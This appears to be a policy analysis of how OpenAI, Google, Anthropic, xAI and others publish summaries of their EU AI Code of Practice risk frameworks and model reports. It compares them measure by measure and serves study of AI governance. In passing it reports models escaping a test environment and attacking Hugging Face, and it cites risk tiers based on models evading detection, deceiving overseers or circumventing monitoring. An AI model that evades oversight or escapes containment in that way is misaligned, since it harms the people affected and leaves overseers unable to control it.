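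Formal proceedings could make some of this material public. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To prove that, the Commission would need to know what the companies had expected their models to do and what precautions they had considered adequate. A Framework or Model Report written before July would be an obvious source, and a published decision might have to describe the relevant passages.

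## Published summaries of the Frameworks

Unless the Commission quotes a Framework in a published decision, outsiders will mostly learn about it from what the company chooses to publish. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories should publish a summary of their Framework and its updates, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The clearest example is a document that OpenAI published on 28 May 2026 and calls its EU summary.

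### When a company must publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the measure in full in *Safety & Security Chapter*, its web edition of the chapter. The measure allows companies to remove sensitive material and exempts a company from publishing a Framework summary if all its models are "similarly safe or safer". A company that sells nine small models that add no risk beyond that of mid-2025 models, and one flagship that is much better at hacking, would lose the exemption and have to consider publishing.

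The measure sets no deadline for publishing a summary. A summary of a Model Report must at least include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but the measure sets no minimum content for a summary of a Framework. Companies don't have to mark where they have removed something, so a reader who finds no threshold for harmful manipulation in a summary can't tell whether the company deleted it or never wrote one.

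The measure doesn't specify who judges whether publication is necessary. Since the signatories are the ones who "will publish", each company makes the initial judgement, and the AI Office can question it. Under Measure 10.1, the Office can ask for a company's record of its key risk management decisions, which arguably include a decision not to publish.

The Office has little leverage if the company disagrees. The Act does not mention these summaries, so the Commission could not fine a company merely for withholding one. It would have to show that doing so breached the Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission could more easily treat the refusal as a failure to follow the Code, and the company would then lose some of the practical benefits of signing.

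Much therefore depends on the word "necessary", which has a strict and a broad reading.

On the strict reading, a company must publish only when publication improves safety in a way that nothing else can. A Framework would rarely meet this condition, because it mostly contains the company's rules and not its findings about a dangerous model. For example, if a company's safeguards depend on cloud resellers checking the identity of customers who want advanced hacking tools, the resellers need to know when the checks apply, but the company could write to them instead of publishing.

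The wording gives this reading some support. Measure 10.2, which covers Framework summaries, begins with "if", whereas Measure 3.5 states that signatories "will publish" their criteria for selecting certain external evaluators, with no condition that publication be necessary.

On the broad reading, companies with the most advanced models should normally publish summaries of their Frameworks, because outside scrutiny is a way of assessing risk. For example, a virologist might notice that a company's threshold for biological weapons covers only known pathogens and explain why a modified pathogen would be just as dangerous.

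The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models is the best argument for the broad reading. If companies had to publish only in rare cases, there would be little reason to exempt those whose models add no risk, so the drafters apparently expected other companies to publish routinely. Under one of the Code's recitals, signatories should also interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This supports the broad reading only if publication reduces risk, which is disputed.

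Measure 10.2 is firmer than the Code's transparency chapter. Under Measure 10.2, signatories promise to publish if their case meets the condition. In Zacherl's edition of the transparency chapter, they are only "encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose their technical documentation to the public.

The broad reading seems somewhat stronger for companies that keep releasing more capable models. But the exemption may exist only so that other companies don't have to argue with the AI Office, and a company could hold the strict reading in good faith. The words "insofar as" also allow a middle course, where a company could publish its thresholds but keep its forecasts confidential.

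The question has mattered less for large American developers since 1 January 2026, when California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that the law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that must publish a framework in California can also use it in the EU with little extra work, so its decision to publish is weak evidence of how it interprets Measure 10.2. A developer not covered by the Californian law has only the Code's conditional wording to guide it.

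### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a 20-page document written for both the California and EU rules. It is the framework that California law requires, and for the EU, OpenAI describes it as "our publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework.

OpenAI also has an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it created in 2023. In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, and the older policy doesn't depend on a compute threshold.

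The document claims to be the EU summary in one sentence of its introduction. OpenAI is vaguer in the announcement, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) and on its help page about the AI Act, where it says that the document explains how its practices align with legal requirements, including the Code. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported the release without mentioning that the document summarised another one. A customer who started from the help page could easily assume that no other document existed.

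The table compares the summary with the items that Measure 1.1 requires in the full Framework. The labels are judgements.

| Item in Measure 1.1 | In the summary | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Existing processes for assessing and reducing risk | Present | Risk identification, testing, safeguards, security and incident response |
| Planned processes | Partly present | An intention to study nuclear, radiological and manipulation risks further, with no dates or measures |
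| Trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons | Partly present | Two examples: an updated model, and reason to think that a model's risks have changed. No justification |
| Risk tiers | Partly present | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. None for harmful manipulation |
| How the tiers determine whether risk is acceptable, and why | Partly present | A "holistic judgment" with safety margins of unstated size. Nothing on how separate risks add up |
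| Safeguards needed at each tier | Partly present | A general list, not matched to tiers |
| Forecasts of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached | Absent | Nothing |
| Influence of governments and other outsiders on decisions | Partly present | Experts may advise on a release. No process for governments |
| Allocation of responsibility | Partly present | Oversight by the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. Other roles mostly left to the Preparedness Framework |
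| How the company updates the Framework | Present | Who may propose changes, who manages them and which boards see them |
| How it determines that an update is confirmed | Partly present | Boards receive material updates "for oversight", but it is unclear who approves them |

The Framework may cover items that the summary omits, and Measure 10.2 does not require a summary to cover every item. The table shows what outsiders can learn from the summary, not whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the AI Office.

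#### The tiers

Tier 1 in each area describes a model of limited danger. The higher tiers matter more:

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps small groups attack at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
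| Chemical and biological weapons | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one from start to finish without human help |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evades detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

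These definitions show roughly what worries OpenAI, but a reader can't use them to tell whether a particular model has reached a tier. If a model broke into 12 of 40 well-defended systems, one tester might consider that "many" and another might not. METR's eight-hour cyber tier leaves less room for such disagreement. The Code requires tiers to be measurable. OpenAI has set performance levels in advance that indicate when a model may have crossed a threshold, but the summary omits them.

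OpenAI also does not state in the summary which tiers its current models have reached, so readers can't check whether it meets the Code's requirement that at least one tier remain unreached.

OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers do not clearly cover a model that programs as well as an expert but is poor at hiding what it is doing. Tier 1 covers models that fall short of experts, while Tier 2 requires both expert-level work and the ability to evade detection. The full text may have a rule for such cases. OpenAI warns that these tiers are exploratory, except where they concern AI improving itself.

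The weapons tiers barely cover nuclear and radiological weapons, although the Code requires every provider to consider them. OpenAI argues that much of the relevant information is classified and that a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and special equipment. Those are reasonable reasons to prioritize biology, but providers must still define a tier for nuclear and radiological weapons.

One of OpenAI's general rules is stricter than the definitions. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. A vague tier does less harm under such a rule because doubt leads to more caution, but outsiders would still need to know how much doubt OpenAI considers enough to apply the rule.

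#### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI gives harmful manipulation its own heading under "Risk tiers" but defines no tier there. It calls its approach exploratory and says that "this risk tier" may change substantially.

OpenAI probably had little to remove on this risk, although a definition that appears only in the confidential text would explain the stray reference. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of developing an approach to this one. It also believes that influence operations are often best dealt with by monitoring how people use a model after release, rather than by testing the model beforehand.

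That view has some merit, because a test can show that a model writes persuasive messages, but the harm in an election depends on how many fake accounts send them and who reads them. The Code still requires a tier for this risk. The published summary has none, and if the confidential Framework has none either, OpenAI has not done what the Code asks. The AI Office can check this by reading the relevant page of the Framework.

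#### The missing forecasts

The summary does not include OpenAI's estimate of when a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far, although METR's example Framework includes a format for such an estimate.

A precise date might count as sensitive commercial information, because it could help a competitor plan its own releases. A wide range, such as "between six and 18 months", would reveal much less, and hospitals or water companies would still know roughly how long they have to strengthen their defences.

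Forecasts are also among the few parts of a Framework that outsiders could later compare with events. One forecast would prove little, because even a good forecaster is sometimes surprised, but a series would be more informative. Suppose a company named a date for each of ten models, judging each model equally likely to arrive before or after its date, and eight arrived early. If the forecasts were sound and independent, eight or more models would arrive early only about 5% of the time. Such a result would be a strong sign that the company underestimated its own progress and might have its safeguards ready too late.

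The test has weaknesses. One company's forecasts are never fully independent, since a single breakthrough can bring several dates forward at once. Outsiders would also need to know when a model had exceeded a tier, which OpenAI's wording leaves open to dispute. Forecasts would be most useful if the tiers were measurable and the company said which one its best model had reached.

#### Responsibility, scope and updates

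OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. In its EU summary, OpenAI does not explain whether this board could stop a release that executives in San Francisco had approved. It refers readers to an appendix of the separate Preparedness Framework for further detail, so they need both documents to learn who decides.

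The processes in the summary apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. They also apply to internal use "in some cases", to deal with the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The Code expects signatories to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, but OpenAI says only that its assessments "may" take place at that stage. This wording does not make clear whether the processes cover models that are only being tested, like those that left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face about seven weeks after OpenAI published the summary.

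OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update. It must send the AI Office an updated Framework within five business days of its confirmation, so the public could learn of a change about three weeks after the Office. OpenAI also counts its yearly reviews from the dates the Californian law and the Code took effect, while under Measure 1.3 they run from the release of a model. The two schedules could differ by months, although OpenAI could avoid the problem by reviewing its Framework by the earlier date.

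### Whether OpenAI had an earlier summary

OpenAI published its summary almost ten months after the duties began on 2 August 2025. It is not known to have presented any earlier document as its EU summary.

The most obvious candidate for an earlier summary is the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published on 15 April 2025, before the Code was final. OpenAI could have declared later that this text would also serve as the summary, but the documents of May 2026 give no sign that it did, and they describe the Preparedness Framework as the company's own policy. The new document also has no changelog and does not mention a predecessor.

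In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared companies' risk policies with the Code's safety chapter and listed the Preparedness Framework as OpenAI's policy. This suggests there was no well-known EU summary at the time, although the comparison could have missed an obscure one.

Whether OpenAI's delay broke the Code depends on how Measure 10.2 is read. On a strict reading, OpenAI may never have had to publish a summary. On a broad reading, a ten-month delay is hard to justify, because OpenAI had already sent its Framework to the AI Office and only needed to shorten it. But the measure sets no deadline, and the Commission had promised leniency during the first year.

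A similar question arises under the Californian law, which had applied for almost five months by 28 May. OpenAI does not explain in the new document which text served as its Californian framework during those months. If there was one, it might have contained much the same information, but that would not make it the EU summary.

### The other signatories

Measure 10.2 does not require a company to label its summary, so a company that tells the AI Office it has published one could be referring to a policy that never mentions the EU. It is therefore important to distinguish between documents that companies say are their summaries and documents that look like summaries.

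#### Anthropic

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework by 19 December 2025. In the announcement, it wrote that this would be its compliance framework for the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements", but did not name the EU. It listed three areas of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and AI sabotage and loss of control.

By 23 July 2026, when Anthropic updated the executive summary of its Transparency Hub, its description of the framework also included harmful manipulation. The listed risks now match the four that every signatory must consider, so Anthropic plausibly uses the framework for the EU as well. But the match is only circumstantial evidence, and these descriptions do not show whether the framework's text identifies it as the EU summary.

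The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, is a less likely candidate. Anthropic calls it voluntary. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but don't treat two of the Code's four risks as separate categories. However, when Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it wrote that the Frameworks the Code requires build on this policy. In the same statement, it called for "public visibility" into AI safety practices but did not promise to publish a summary of its EU Framework.

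#### Google

Google has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework since May 2024, according to the safety page of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The latest, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1, dated 17 April. It does not refer to the Code or the AI Act, and it contains no statement that it summarises another document.

Some of its wording is nevertheless very close to the Code's:

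- Google will review the document at least once a year, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has been "materially undermined". Measure 1.3 uses the same test.
- Google's risk assessments may consider the chance that safeguards are "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". The same three verbs appear in Measure 4.1.
- Google added a security level aimed at insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing. Those are the two groups that every signatory's Security Goal must include.

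These similarities suggest that Google revised the text with the Code in mind. It may have wanted one set of internal rules that would also satisfy the AI Office. It is still unclear whether Google regards the public version as its summary.

Google's document is in some respects more informative than OpenAI's about the items in Measure 1.1. It includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google, much like OpenAI, warns that this threshold is exploratory and could change, but it still published a definition. It also recommends a security level for each of its "critical" thresholds.

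The document gives less detail on other items. Google says it may not decide on specific safeguards until a model reaches a threshold, whereas Measure 1.1 requires companies to outline them beforehand. The governance section is one paragraph and names no committee or executive. Like OpenAI, Google gives no expected date for reaching the next threshold, although it sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may soon be close to one.

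The passage on disclosure is also hard to reconcile with the Code. Google says it aims to share information with governments when a model reaches a critical threshold and poses "an unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, but signatories have promised to send their Frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office whether or not that happens. Google may send them without mentioning it in this document.

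#### xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI

xAI published its Risk Management Framework on 20 August 2025, 18 days after the duties began. The timing makes it a plausible EU summary, especially as xAI signed only the safety chapter. But companies had been publishing frameworks of this kind since before the Code existed, so the date is weak evidence.

The table gives the status of each document. Where the status is "Unconfirmed", the company may still have published a document, and that document may mention the EU.

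| Company | Public document | Date | Status as an EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | OpenAI says that it is the summary |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Not presented as the summary |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Unconfirmed: Anthropic refers to "other regulatory requirements" |
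| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Revised February 2026 | Unconfirmed: a voluntary policy, on which Anthropic says the EU Frameworks build |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No such claim, and no mention of the Code or the Act |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Amazon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
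| Mistral AI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The other 15 signatories may have no Framework to summarise. In a statement published with the Code and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. That range includes companies that have not signed, so it gives a rough upper limit on how many summaries could exist.

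## Published summaries of the Model Reports

No signatory appears to have published a text labelled as the summary of a Model Report, or to have announced that another document serves as one, although OpenAI has labelled one document as the public summary of its Framework. The closest public equivalent is the system card, also called a model card, in which a developer describes a new model's tests and safeguards. A system card could count as the summary, because Measure 10.2 does not require companies to label it.

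### What a summary must contain

As with Frameworks, companies have to publish these summaries only where that is "necessary". But under the AI Office's Code, a Model Report summary must at least include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security mitigations. Safety mitigations, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, affect what the model does for users. Security mitigations, such as encrypting the model's weights, protect the model itself.

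A company could probably meet the minimum in a page. It might write that its model could help a beginner make a known pathogen, that a filter blocks such requests, that tests found little danger in the other three risk areas, and that only a few employees can access the weights. The minimum leaves out the reasons for accepting the risks, the safety margins and the names of outside testers. From such a summary alone, readers would learn what the company concluded but have little basis for judging whether it was right.

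Measure 10.2 also covers updates, so a company that revises a Model Report should consider revising the summary too. For its most capable models, that could mean a new summary every six months. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits to slightly less than the Code calls for. Every six months, it will "determine whether to update" its Model Reports, and it considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception omits "materially" and also refers to the model's propensities and affordances. If OpenAI connected an old model to a new tool, the Code would still call for the six-monthly update, but OpenAI's wording might let the company skip it. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, but it makes no similar promise about updates.

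The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models applies to each model separately, so a company might have to publish a summary for its flagship but not for a cheaper model released the same month. Anthropic uses similar reasoning on its Transparency Hub for two models from September 2026, though under its own Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the Code. It concludes that Sonnet 5.5 does not reach its higher thresholds for weapons and autonomy because the more capable Opus 5.5 did not. To use Opus 5.5 as a reference model under the Code, Anthropic would first have to send the AI Office the Model Report on Opus 5.5. If it used the 15-day delay, the full report might not have arrived when Sonnet 5.5 came out.

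A model that is less capable overall does not necessarily pose less risk of every kind. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 did better than two stronger models on part of one biology test. Anthropic also warns that a less capable model can behave in ways its developer did not intend. Under the Code, Haiku 5.5 could still qualify if its better score did not materially change the risk, but Anthropic would have to justify that in the Model Report.

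### What the companies call their documents

OpenAI comes closest to explaining how its documents relate. It says it records the results of its risk assessments in a "Safety and Security Model Report" and "also" publishes details in system cards or other reporting, which suggests that the documents are separate but share some content.

However, OpenAI adds in brackets that California's law refers to Model Reports as "Transparency Reports". According to TensorFeed, a website that summarises the law, developers must publish those reports before deployment. If OpenAI wrote one document for both purposes, its Model Reports would be public. OpenAI more likely means that the two reports have similar functions, and that its system cards meet the Californian requirement.

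OpenAI's other statements don't settle the question. On its help page about the AI Act, OpenAI says it publishes its training-data summaries under Article 53, but it mentions system cards only as a source of more information about safety. In its July 2026 post on Europe, OpenAI listed system cards among the work that supports the Code and wrote that it had published them "for years", so it did not create them for the EU.

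Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a section headed "Model Report", with short summaries of the company's system cards. The heading may not come from the Code, because Anthropic was already using it on 3 June 2025, five weeks before the Commission published the final text. Drafts of the Code had used the term by then, so Anthropic could have borrowed it from them. That is less likely because the section includes tests of whether a model treats political views fairly, which have little to do with the Code's four risks.

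Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, written for EU purposes, links to the company's system cards in the entry for the model's name, under the label "Model Card". Anthropic thus treats the system cards as the standard public description of its models, but this does not show that it regards them as Model Report summaries.

Google publishes two kinds of document that resemble a Model Report and its summary. According to Google DeepMind's safety page, its safety reports give full results and its model cards summarize them. Google bases the safety reports on its own Frontier Safety Framework. In July 2026 the page listed a safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had released newer models.

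xAI's cards have moved closer to the Code's list of risks. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, the company divided the risks into malicious use and loss of control, following its Risk Management Framework. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for harmful manipulation. It also covers loss of control, so all four of the Code's risks now appear. But xAI attributes the tests of dangerous capabilities to its "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title close to the Californian law's term for such documents.

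Mistral AI seems to publish the least. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the card for Mistral Medium 3.5 as covering the model's capabilities, access and pricing. This description is second-hand, and Mistral may have published safety results elsewhere. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that it does not communicate about its training datasets, but this is weak evidence of whether it is willing to publish safety results.

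### Release by release

The table covers releases from August 2025 to October 2026. "Unconfirmed" leaves open whether a document mentions the Code or came out on time.

| Release | Public document | Out on release day? | Mentions the Code, the AI Office or the EU Model Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | System card | Probably, given OpenAI's stated practice | Unconfirmed |
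| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | System card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Model card and safety report | Card: yes. Report: dated only "November 2025" | Report: not in its opening sections. Card: unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Model card, 19 February | Probably | Unconfirmed |
| xAI Grok 4.20 | System card, 7 April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed: it cites xAI's own framework |
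| Anthropic Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | System card, edited later | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6, July 2026 | System cards for a limited preview and for the wider launch | Preview: yes. Wider launch: probably | Unconfirmed: both cite the Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | System card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Model card, 13 August | Probably | Unconfirmed |
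| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | System card and hub summary | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5, September 2026 | System card and hub summary | Unconfirmed | Hub summary: no. Card: unconfirmed |
| Google Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September 2026 | Model card, updated 13 October | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
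| Anthropic Claude Haiku 5.5, October 2026 | System card and hub summary | Hub summary: within about a day | Hub summary: no. Card: unconfirmed |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Model card | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

A mention of the Code would be useful evidence, but its absence proves little, because a summary needs no label.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page gives a single "published or updated" date for each card, so Google may have published the Argon card on 30 September, when 9to5Google reported the model's announcement, and revised it two weeks later, or it may have first published the card in October. Even a late card would not necessarily break the Code, which sets no deadline for summaries.

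Under EU rules, the relevant date is when the company places the model on the Union market, which can differ from the launch day. For example, at the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, and it published a system card that day. If one of the partners was a European company, the Model Report may have been due then. Otherwise, it may not have been due until the wider launch, when the system card was already public. The training-data summaries that the Act requires have a field for the date of placement, so outsiders can sometimes find it there.

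### The Gemini 3 Pro report, item by item

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is useful to compare with the Code because it covers one model and Google wrote it after the duties had begun. Its opening sections describe how Google identified and modelled the risks, its main results in each area, and its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table compares those sections with Measures 7.1 to 7.5, so the later sections or the model card may contain items marked "Not there".

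| Measure | Required item | In the opening sections |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Architecture, training method and data | Not there |
| 7.1 | Capabilities | Present, for the risk areas that Google tests |
| 7.1 | Past and expected use, including work on other models | Not there |
| 7.1 | Versions, with their different risks and safeguards | Partly: an earlier test version and the final one |
| 7.1 | Model specification and system prompt | Not there |
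| 7.2 | Justification for accepting the risks | Partly: the conclusion and the rule behind it |
| 7.2 | Safety margins | Partly: Google uses one but does not state its size |
| 7.2 | Conditions that would defeat the justification | Partly: a general rule for reassessing later versions |
| 7.2 | How the company decided to proceed | Partly: outside findings played a role, but nothing on who approved the release |
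| 7.3 | How the company identified risks | Present |
| 7.3 | Results of risk modelling | Partly: methods, with few of the resulting estimates |
| 7.3 | Probability and severity of each risk | Not there |
| 7.3 | Risk with safeguards, compared with the fully tested model | Not there |
| 7.3 | Evaluation methods and results | Present for weapons, in brief for other areas |
| 7.3 | Five random samples from each evaluation | Not there |
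| 7.3 | Testers' access and resources | Not there |
| 7.3 | Safety mitigations and their limitations | Partly: Google mentions mitigations but does not describe them |
| 7.3 | Security Goal and security measures | Not there |
| 7.3 | Plans for the next six months | Not there |
| 7.4 | External evaluators' reports | Partly: Google summarises their findings |
| 7.4 | Reasons for choosing the evaluators | Partly: general criteria, no names |
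| 7.5 | Changes in the wider risk landscape | Not there |

These sections would not meet the minimum for a summary on their own. They include high-level results but do not describe the safety mitigations or mention how Google protects the model's weights.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, criticized Google for not naming the testers. He saw no reason for the secrecy, since known testers could at least have confirmed Google's basic account on release day. The AI Office should know more about them, because a Model Report must explain the choice of evaluators.

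The outside testers also worked on an earlier version of the model. Google writes that the final version was not materially more capable and that the company ran some further weapons tests on it. That may well be right, but readers have to trust Google's comparison of the two versions, whereas the AI Office can ask for the scores.

Google admits that it has not yet set explicit risk acceptance criteria for its tests of whether a model can deceive its overseers. This could cause difficulty in a confidential report, because the Code requires such criteria for loss of control. Google might argue that its thresholds for automated AI research meet this requirement.

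Some of the wording suggests that Google had the Code in mind. Google mostly writes about "severe" risks, but in the passage on outside testers it refers to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", which is the Code's phrase. It also says there that the testers' findings informed its decision, a point that Measure 7.2 requires companies to address. Google may have adapted these lines from a text it prepared for the AI Office, or its staff may have picked up the Code's vocabulary.

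Anthropic's hub summary of Sonnet 5.5 is much shorter than Google's report and closer to the length that seems intended in Measure 10.2. It covers the results on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and unintended behaviour, and it describes the filters against requests for weapons advice. It doesn't include results on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people, or any information on protecting the weights. Anthropic refers readers to the full system card, which may fill these gaps.

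### Why a system card may differ from the confidential report

A system card serves other purposes besides informing people about EU risks. TensorFeed lists what California's law requires in a transparency report, including a model's uses, its restrictions, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessment and the role of outside evaluators. The list doesn't include random samples or six-month plans, so a developer could comply with California's law using a card that lacked both.

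The two legal systems also define the risks differently. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The AI Act also covers effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, and the Code lists privacy and non-discrimination among the risks companies should consider. If a company found that its new model could work out people's medical conditions from their public posts, it might have to analyse this for the AI Office but could leave it out of a card focused on mass casualties.

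Companies also organise their cards around their own policies. In its introduction, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models as "High" for cyber and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. These ratings come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, not from the numbered tiers in its EU summary. None of the three ratings covers harmful manipulation, though "High" may roughly correspond to Tier 2.

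Because customers and journalists read system cards, a developer has reason to put good news first. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes safety results that had worsened since earlier models, which Anthropic reported beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic did disclose the results, so the criticism concerns emphasis. A confidential report could have the same emphasis, but the officials who read it can demand the underlying data.

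The same researchers criticised a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without users being explicitly told. A Model Report must describe all safety mitigations, including any that a company would rather not publicise. Anthropic later edited the card to describe a changed safeguard on the development of advanced AI models, which may be the one the researchers criticised. If the change was significant enough to require an updated Model Report, Anthropic should also have sent one to the AI Office. The public changelog shows that Anthropic revised the card, but not whether it updated the Model Report.

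Cards can also be much less precise about testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares public accounts of the techniques that developers use to bring out a model's full abilities. It notes that OpenAI listed techniques for GPT-5, such as removing the model's training to refuse requests, but did not say which tests used which technique. This matters because a low score on a biology test means little if the model refused to answer. OpenAI would have to explain in a Model Report which techniques it used in each test.

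In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi criticises several companies' cards more broadly. He argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a test result to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, readers have to rely on the company's judgement and can only partly trace how the company reached it. The justification that Measure 7.2 requires should give the AI Office more of this reasoning.

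Developers publish some of what a card lacks in other documents. OpenAI publishes the specification for its models' behaviour, and Anthropic publishes separate Risk Reports. In one of these, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from unintended behaviour from very low to low, after incidents during cybersecurity testing. A reader could piece together a fair part of a Model Report from such documents. System prompts may be harder to collect. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* interprets Measure 7.1 as covering the prompts for every product in which the company uses the model, including its website, mobile apps and programming interface.

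Companies also reuse their own texts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for information on limitations and acceptable use. A Model Report may also refer to other documents, so a company could build one from its system card and add a confidential annex with the samples, security details and plans. The public and confidential texts would then agree closely. Another company might have its lawyers write the Model Report separately from the same test results, and the two texts could differ in ways that nobody outside the AI Office would notice.

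Neither the companies nor the AI Office has publicly confirmed that any card matches the report on the same model. A developer could make the connection clear by including the Model Report's version number and date in the card. Updated reports already include both, and neither would reveal anything sensitive.

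## How outsiders have assessed documents they cannot read

Nobody outside the AI Office can easily compare a model's system card with its Model Report, so researchers have tried to judge what companies do under the Code indirectly. Some have matched public documents to the Code's measures or graded the documents, and one group has tested the models itself. None of them used a confidential Framework or Model Report, and some researchers now want independent auditors to have access to these documents.

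### Matching public documents to the Code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages relevant to each measure in the safety commitments of the Code's third draft. The passages are taken from the safety frameworks, model cards and similar documents of over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, the paper includes passages from at least five companies.

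That finding was useful while the drafters were negotiating, because a company could not easily call a measure unworkable if five competitors described doing something similar. It is much less informative about any one company. If there were 15 companies and each measure had precedents at exactly five of them, the average company would match only a third of the measures. In a talk the following month, *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Siméon Campos (2025), who co-wrote the mapping, said that companies had been "cherry picking" different practices and that none did better than the others on everything.

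Also, a passage shows only that a company described a practice, not that the practice was good enough. A card that mentions outside testers would match a measure on external evaluation even if the testers had the model for only two days. Under the final Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. The researchers wrote that their report was not meant to indicate legal compliance.

The mapping was out of date almost as soon as it appeared on 11 July 2025. The Commission had published the final Code the day before, with ten safety commitments instead of the draft's sixteen. The mapping is now mainly a record of what companies said they did before the duties began.

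### Scoring what companies publish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared developers' published tests with one requirement of the Code, Appendix 3.2 on elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out a model's full abilities, for example by giving it software tools or many attempts. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art and that match what a likely attacker could do.

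The institute took one model from each of eight developers and listed the techniques each developer had reported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported some. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

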